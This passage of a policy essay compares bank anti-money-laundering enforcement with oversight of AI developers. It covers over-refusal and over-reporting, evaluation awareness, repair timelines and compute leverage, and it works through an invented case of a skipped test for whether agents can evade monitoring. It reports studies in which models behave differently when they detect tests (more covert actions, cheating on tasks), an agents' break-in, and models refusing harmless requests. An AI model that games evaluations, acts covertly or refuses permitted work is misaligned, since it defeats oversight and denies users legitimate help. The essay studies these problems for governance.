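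The OCC named Bank of America in the October report about a day after fining it $750 million for weak defences against money laundering. Both complaints could be right, because a bank can miss real launderers while dropping harmless customers. But a manager with a doubtful customer now risks one penalty for keeping the account and another for closing it. The safest choice may be to keep the account and report it repeatedly, which would add to the excess reports. Because these reports are secret, someone who loses an account over suspected laundering may reasonably suspect politics, which makes the dispute harder to resolve.

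### Judging a programme by whether it works

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal is partly meant to reduce this waste. Under it, regulators would judge AML programmes more by their effectiveness and would let banks move staff from low risks to high ones. A bank could then spend less time on a school that deposits its canteen's cash every Friday, and more on foreign wires. According to Gibson Dunn, FinCEN does not intend "regulatory second-guessing" of reasonable decisions about resources. According to PYMNTS, FinCEN also told banks in separate guidance that they need not record why they decided against filing a report, and that repeat reviews of customers already reported are optional.

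The aim is sensible, but nobody can judge effectiveness well until the police record which reports help them. The freedom over resources could also protect banks that spend too little on compliance. TD's executives would presumably have called their flat budgets reasonable, and an examiner might have found it harder to object in the first year, before the failures were obviously systemic. If banks stop recording why they didn't report something, examiners will have less information for redoing an analyst's work.

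### Models that refuse harmless requests

There is much less evidence about AI developers than about banks, so most of the comparison is inference. Takáts extended the theory beyond banking to manufacturers and auditors. Manufacturers who fear lawsuits over a missing warning print so many warnings that customers stop reading them. Auditors who face heavy penalties for omissions have a similar reason to report too much.

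An AI developer will be blamed if its model helps someone make a weapon, but few people will notice if the model won't tell a nurse how a toxin affects the lungs. If one in a million questions about toxins comes from a dangerous person, a model that refuses them all blocks 999,999 legitimate questions for every dangerous one.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured this trade-off in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested filters meant to stop people from tricking a model into giving dangerous answers. An early version resisted attacks but refused too many harmless questions. A later one blocked most attacks and raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests. Better filters can evidently avoid many needless refusals, but an average over all users is a poor guide to the effect on biologists, whose questions the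 filters are most likely to block.

Developers have a stronger commercial reason than banks to avoid this error. Refusals annoy paying customers, whereas the bank was losing money on the money transfer shop. That incentive is probably weakest for small groups with risky-looking questions, such as virologists and computer security testers, because a developer might find it cheaper to refuse the whole group than to check who is genuine.

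### Incident reports that nobody can read

AI law, by contrast, currently requires too little reporting, since OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' July break-in. A legislature could overcorrect by requiring developers to report any "suspicious" action by an AI agent, with large fines for omissions. If a developer's agents took 100 million actions a day and its monitoring flagged one in 10,000, the developer would send 10,000 reports a day. Ten officials who each read 20 reports a day would read 2% of them.

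AI also makes reports cheaper to write. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to cause a surge in banks' suspicious activity reports, with a risk of more noise. Takáts's model predicts the same. In the invented example, cutting the cost of a report from $100 to $5 lowers the fine at which the bank reports everything from $1.8 million to about $89,000. If a report costs less than about 63 cents, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything.

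Officials can use AI to read reports too, and a detailed report can convey much more than the yes-or-no signal in the model. But AI also makes reports easier to write, and nobody knows yet whether easier reading will make up for that.

### Evaluations that only fill a file

The state AI laws penalize a developer for skipping a test that its safety framework promises, but not for running a test that is no longer useful. Suppose a framework lists 40 tests, and every recent model gets full marks on 15 of them. The developer would have to revise the framework and publish a justification to drop those 15, while running them might take only an afternoon. So it keeps them, and the one worrying result appears on page 180 of the release report. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens at AI developers, but company reporting has grown in much this way. Takáts cites a finding that the average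 annual report of a Fortune 500 company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000.

### Reporting rules that would reduce the waste

Incident rules should list specific events that developers must report, rather than requiring them to report suspicions. "An agent entered an outside system without permission" is a clear trigger that most agent actions would not meet. Each report should give the worst plausible outcome and the developer's estimate of how likely it was, so that officials can read the most serious reports first. Developers could report minor events as counts in a quarterly table, and officials could request the logs behind any figure.

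Fines should be heaviest for hiding an incident or failing to look for one. A developer that made an honest misjudgement should pay little or nothing if it wrote down its reasons at the time. Officials could check a random sample of those notes. This would preserve, for serious events only, the kind of record that FinCEN now lets banks skip.

Officials should have duties too. They could tell the developer within 30 days whether a report was useful, and publish each year what share of reports led to any action. If the share stayed near zero for one type of event, they should stop requiring individual reports on it.

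Developers should publish the share of dangerous requests that a model answered alongside the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it refused. A framework could also list which decision each evaluation might change. The developer could then drop an evaluation that no longer affects any decision, provided an outside evaluator agreed.

Charging AI developers Takáts's reporting fee would be a mistake at present. Officials receive too few reports about AI incidents, and a fee would give developers another reason not to report.

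## Differences between banks and AI developers that affect every tool

The tools described so far would carry over to AI only if developers resemble banks closely enough, and there are five reasons to doubt that they do. Nobody has settled how to test an AI model. Developers replace their models faster than banks finish fixing compliance failures, and they need little from governments. Officials may be afraid to punish developers, and some of the harm from AI could be impossible to undo.

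### Models that may notice the test

An examiner can test a bank's software by entering a fake payment and checking whether it triggers an alert, because the software applies the same rules to fake and real payments. But an AI model can often detect that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it would in normal use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would earn 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. But Li and colleagues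 asked the models outright, so the scores probably overstate what models notice unprompted. The scores also don't show that a model acts on what it notices.

Other experiments suggest that some models do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes one on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers deleted the reasoning in which o3 considered whether it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in another run, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If an order had required a rate below 15%, the model would have passed at 13.2% and failed at 24.2%.

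A newer model showed a larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempts models to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

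OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correctly explaining the test's purpose substantially improved its results, and a wrong explanation substantially worsened them. Some models may therefore fail a test because they misread its purpose.

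These results don't show that tests always make models look better than they are, so a regulator can't simply demand a higher score to compensate. Developers' own reports don't supply a rule for adjusting scores either. Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. METR (2026) had a similar concern about Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, although it agreed with the report overall. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model said so often that it was in a test.

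Banks differ less from AI developers here than they seem to, because nobody can measure how much laundering a bank prevents either. Bank examiners check a settled list of things, such as whether staff filed a report within 30 days, and infer from those how well the bank prevents laundering. Officials supervising AI developers could also check processes, but there is less agreement on which ones matter.

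*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, watching closely how developers apply them, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. This assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it. That seems right for now, but principles cost more to enforce and leave companies less certain about what is required, so the approach depends on having capable examiners.

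In the meantime, an order should rely as far as possible on evidence that the model can't influence, such as network design and access records. Where officials need to test behaviour, the testers should be able to look inside the model. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated. Apollo stands to benefit from wider access for evaluators, but these figures support its case for that access.

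### How many models would pass during one repair

Anthropic introduced at least seven models in about nine months. It published its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, followed on 7 April, and the company's report on Opus 4.7 came out the same month. By 12 November, cheema could compare four more models: Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

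Some of these are sister models, so following one line is fairer. Opus went from 4.6 to 4.7, 5 and 5.5, which is three upgrades in at most nine months. The table assumes one upgrade every three months. Its last column counts only whole-number generations, at roughly one a year.

| Bank repair | Length | Upgrades in that time | Whole generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America's order, still unfinished when the OCC fined it | 22 months | 7 | 2 |
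| Commonwealth Bank's repair plan, from approval to completion | 39 months | 13 | 3 |
| HSBC's agreement with prosecutors | 60 months | 20 | 5 |
| Wells Fargo's asset cap | 88 months | 29 | 7 |

An upgrade does not always undo a repair. A gateway that blocks agents from outside networks may work just as well for Opus 5.5 as for Opus 5. But an upgrade can overturn beliefs about how a model behaves. Four days before reporting the result on Fable 5.2, peralice had published a post on how models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test. Research published on a normal schedule lags further behind. *EvalDetectBench* appeared in September, and its best-scoring model was Opus 4.6, from February.

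AI developers should also be able to finish repairs faster than banks. HSBC had to fix monitoring in more than 60 countries, and former staff told BuzzFeed News that one of its main programs flagged a payment in one country but ignored the same kind in another. A developer has far fewer systems, mostly built in the past few years by people who still work there. The hypothetical repair order gave its developer 60 days to contain test agents and 180 days to complete a look-back, so even the look-back would span only two upgrades.

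The speed of AI development is therefore a reason to write orders that cover the company and its controls, and that require new tests at each upgrade, as in that hypothetical order. An order that named one model could be irrelevant before it was finished. But speed is a weak reason to give up on orders altogether.

### What a government can withhold

A bank can't operate without a licence, and a global bank can't do much business without access to dollar payments. Both were at stake for HSBC in 2012. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, says the OCC told other agencies that a guilty plea would require the OCC's head to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the charter of HSBC's US bank. British officials worried about anything that threatened HSBC's ability to clear dollars.

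No developer needs a licence to train a model, but developers do need other things from governments:

| What a developer needs | Who can withhold it | Could officials use it over a safety failure today? |
|---|---|---|
| European customers | European Commission | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model |
| New York customers | New York State | Only if the developer hasn't registered |
| Government contracts | The agencies that buy AI | Yes, if the contract sets safety terms |
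| Advanced chips | US Commerce Department, through export controls | Mainly for shipments abroad |
| Sites and electricity for data centres | State and local authorities, utilities | Hardly, since permits concern land, power and pollution |
| Approval for a restructuring | State attorneys general | Only while the company is asking |

Government contracts are the easiest tool to use, because the government can set conditions as a buyer without a new law. Apollo suggests writing testing standards into government purchases of AI for high-stakes work. But losing the government as a customer would hurt a developer with billions in private revenue much less than losing dollar payments would hurt a bank.

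Computing power is the closest equivalent to dollar clearing, because every frontier developer needs enormous amounts of it and few companies can supply it. Schuett and colleagues point to proposals that would make cloud companies check who their large customers are, much as banks check theirs. A law could go further and forbid cloud companies to serve a developer that is defying a safety order. That would work less well against a developer that already has its own data centres and chips.

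Officials could also abuse the power to cut off a developer's computing. Mehta (2026) warns in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that an official body with a strong hold over developers could demand secret access to their systems or punish companies that had lost political favour. A law that grants this power should therefore name the breaches that justify using it and give the developer a quick hearing in court.

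A bigger threat does not always give officials more influence. A former HSBC manager told BuzzFeed News that nobody at the top seemed worried about losing the bank's charter, and that the message to staff was to make it look as if the bank was doing more. Revoking the charter would have done so much damage that employees could reasonably expect officials not to do it. Suspending one use of an AI model is a much smaller threat, but a developer has more reason to believe that officials will carry it out.

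### Too big to jail

Prosecutors came close to demanding a guilty plea from HSBC. The Republican staff obtained Treasury emails that show how the idea died:

- **4 September 2012:** The head of the Justice Department's money laundering section told other agencies that the department was considering a guilty plea. Her section had recommended one.
- **10 September:** George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting a bank like HSBC could spread financial trouble, especially in Europe and Asia. He also implied that the United States was treating British banks unfairly.
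- **11 September:** Britain's bank regulator told the American agencies that even a threat to revoke the charter could cause a global financial disaster.
- **7 November:** Attorney General Eric Holder joined a meeting with the bank's executives, where the department offered a deferred prosecution agreement.

The department also asked the Treasury how a criminal case would affect the financial system. David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, later testified that the Treasury could not give a meaningful assessment. The department therefore seems to have held back because of a danger whose size nobody in the US government had established.

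The department's public explanations varied. Eleven days before the settlement, Lanny Breuer, head of the Criminal Division, said prosecutors should consider whether a case would hurt employees and other companies that had done nothing wrong. At the announcement, he stressed that HSBC was being punished heavily and that the department could prosecute if the bank broke the agreement (*Assistant Attorney General Lanny A. Breuer Speaks at the HSBC Press Conference*). In March 2013, Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. In May, he told the House that banks were "not too big to jail".

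The emails are good evidence that fear of the consequences mattered, but they record Treasury officials' accounts of the Justice Department's thinking. The staff who wrote the report worked for Republicans investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee never formally adopted it.

HSBC's importance seems to have helped it on smaller points as well. The department described its offer as take-it-or-leave-it, yet the bank negotiated for another month. Under a draft, a failing compliance score would have cost executives their bonus for the year, but under the final version it "could" cost senior executives theirs.

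The fear now looks exaggerated, because TD pleaded guilty in 2024 and kept serving its customers. But TD is less central to world finance than HSBC, which the British regulator ranked as the second most systemically important bank in the world. TD's survival therefore doesn't prove that HSBC would have survived too.

Convicting an AI developer would be less likely to start a panic than convicting a bank, because the developer holds no deposits and many of its customers could move to a competitor. Officials are more likely to fear losing ground to other countries. An official who believes that the leading country in AI will gain lasting economic and military power may think that any order that slows an American developer helps China.

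The federal government is already reluctant to make rules for AI developers. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws, and Mehta notes that in 2025 the government reoriented CAISI, its AI testing centre, towards standards and innovation. It is harder to say whether federal officials would also refuse to punish a developer for breaking a rule, because there is no federal safety statute to break.

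States may be bolder, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests. In 2012, federal agencies moved at what one Treasury official called "alarming speed" to settle with HSBC before New York's bank regulator could act. A state that moves first can evidently put pressure on federal agencies. The episode is less encouraging for Europe, because an American administration could defend a developer against the European Commission much as Osborne defended HSBC.

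Competition between countries can also be a reason to enforce. A developer with poor security may lose its model weights to the rival that officials worry about, so even a government that cares only about winning should want strict security orders.

### Harm that nobody can repair

Drug traffickers laundered money through HSBC's American bank from 2006 to 2010. The OCC issued an order against the bank in 2010 but put off deciding on a penalty. Two years later, the OCC (2012) fined the bank $500 million, partly because the bank had not fully complied with that order.

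Late enforcement can still help at a bank, because laundering consists of many separate payments and fixing the bank's controls can stop later ones. The harm behind those payments is often permanent, such as a death from drugs, but it usually builds up over time. An AI model that helped someone start a pandemic could do most of its damage in a single event, before officials had begun to investigate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also points out that developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights.

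Most AI harm so far has not been catastrophic. The July break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but investigators could study it and engineers could close the security gap. Bank-style enforcement suits such cases fairly well, but with rare catastrophes, waiting for proof means waiting too long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early is also risky and may lock in measures that don't work.

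Bank regulators faced a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis. International rules known as Basel III then required banks to hold more capital for riskier business, so that they could absorb losses nobody had predicted. Mehta proposes something similar, in two parts, for the AI that developers use internally.

In an early-warning system, developers' staff, outside testers and independent researchers would report to a government coordinator any dangerous abilities, thefts or signs that a model was escaping control. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists who had agreed in advance what to do, such as isolating a network. It would also look for patterns across companies. If the same trick for defeating safeguards worked at two developers, the coordinator could warn the others.

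The other part is a set of safety buffers. Mehta would estimate how much damage a model could do as

exposure = C × A × R

where C is the computation used to train it, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, the last two on a scale from 0 to 1. Take a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.1. Its exposure is 8 × 10²⁴. If the developer then connects it to most of the company's software and its reach rises to 0.5, the exposure becomes five times as large, and the developer owes more testing, tighter isolation or a slower rollout.

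A second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can only send the model questions would count as 200, while 300 hours by the same testers with full access to its internals would count as 300. This rewards developers for giving outside testers more access. A third measure tracks how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Requirements would rise across the industry when capabilities advanced quickly and ease when progress slowed.

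The formula looks more exact than it is. If the estimates of autonomy and reach could each be wrong by a factor of two, the exposure could be wrong by a factor of four. The formula would also have rated OpenAI's agents as nearly harmless just before the July break-in, because they were in a closed test environment and seemed to have almost no reach. Mehta anticipates this kind of error and would set a minimum reach for highly capable models. As with other behavioural tests, the model may recognize the tests behind the score for safe behaviour, which makes the score less reliable.

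Developers could also manipulate the numbers they report. Banks did so by choosing flattering assumptions when they calculated their own risks, until regulators required their results to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes standard tables for AI as well, but acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in some respects. There is no balance sheet to audit, AI can change within weeks, and no central bank can step in to stop a crisis once a dangerous system has spread. The two US agencies that would run the scheme have no mandate to require reports, so it would begin as a voluntary pilot.

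The warning system should come first because it needs no agreed measure of risk, and a government could learn from it even if only a few developers took part. The buffers could do harm if officials relied on them before anyone had checked that higher scores corresponded to greater danger.

### One missing test, followed for a year

The differences matter most when they combine, as an invented case shows. On 1 March 2027 a large Californian developer releases a model that it also sells in New York and Europe. The developer had promised in its safety framework to test whether the model's agents could get around the company's monitoring. Managers dropped the test to save time, over a safety researcher's written objection. The company truthfully states in its release report that it "assessed the risk of losing control", because it ran other tests on the subject, and nobody has been hurt.

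The last column of the table imagines a supervisor with a bank examiner's powers.

| | California | New York | EU | Bank-style supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | The attorney general can open an investigation and send a subpoena | The attorney general can do the same; DIGIT can ask questions | The AI Office can request the test records | An examiner can read the launch papers and interview the researcher |
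| First month | The developer hands over files or disputes the subpoena | Much the same | The AI Office can begin testing the model if the records don't settle the matter | The supervisor can send the board a finding, with a date for running the test |
| First year | The state can sue, or settle on terms that a court enforces | The state can sue or settle | The Commission can require safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose a fine | The agency can escalate to a consent order, a fine or a limit on growth |

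None of the three governments can act until it learns about the missing test. A missing test is not a reportable incident in California or New York. An attentive reader might notice that the release report never mentions the test, but the report's vague wording makes that less likely. In the first week, the governments are most likely to find out from the researcher, whom SB 53 protects because the researcher's job is to assess risk.

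Even with a tip, a year is a short time for an enforcement case. California took until mid-November to sue over the July 2026 break-in, even though the break-in was public and embarrassing. A case about a test that never happened, with no victim, would probably move more slowly. If the developer upgraded every three months, it would have replaced the model four times by March 2028. A court could still impose a penalty, but an order to fix the original model would protect almost nobody.

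The developer might also run the test in April and announce that the model had passed. That wouldn't undo the violation, and officials should be careful about relying on the result. They should ask how often the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested, and whether it still passed when testers removed the clues that gave the test away. The EU's AI Office could also repeat the test itself. If the developer had published the model's weights, however, copies would remain in circulation even after a European order to withdraw the model.

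A bank-style supervisor would have a large advantage in the first month. It could tell the board that the company had broken its own rule without needing a tip, a victim or a court ruling, and it could ask the company to limit the agents' access until the test was done. It might not use these powers promptly, since HSBC's supervisor had similar ones and waited for years.

The supervisor could do even more before the release if the developer was already under an order. If the order required approval for risky new products, as Bank of America's does, the developer would have had to submit its test results in February. An examiner comparing them with the framework would then have seen before the release that one was missing.
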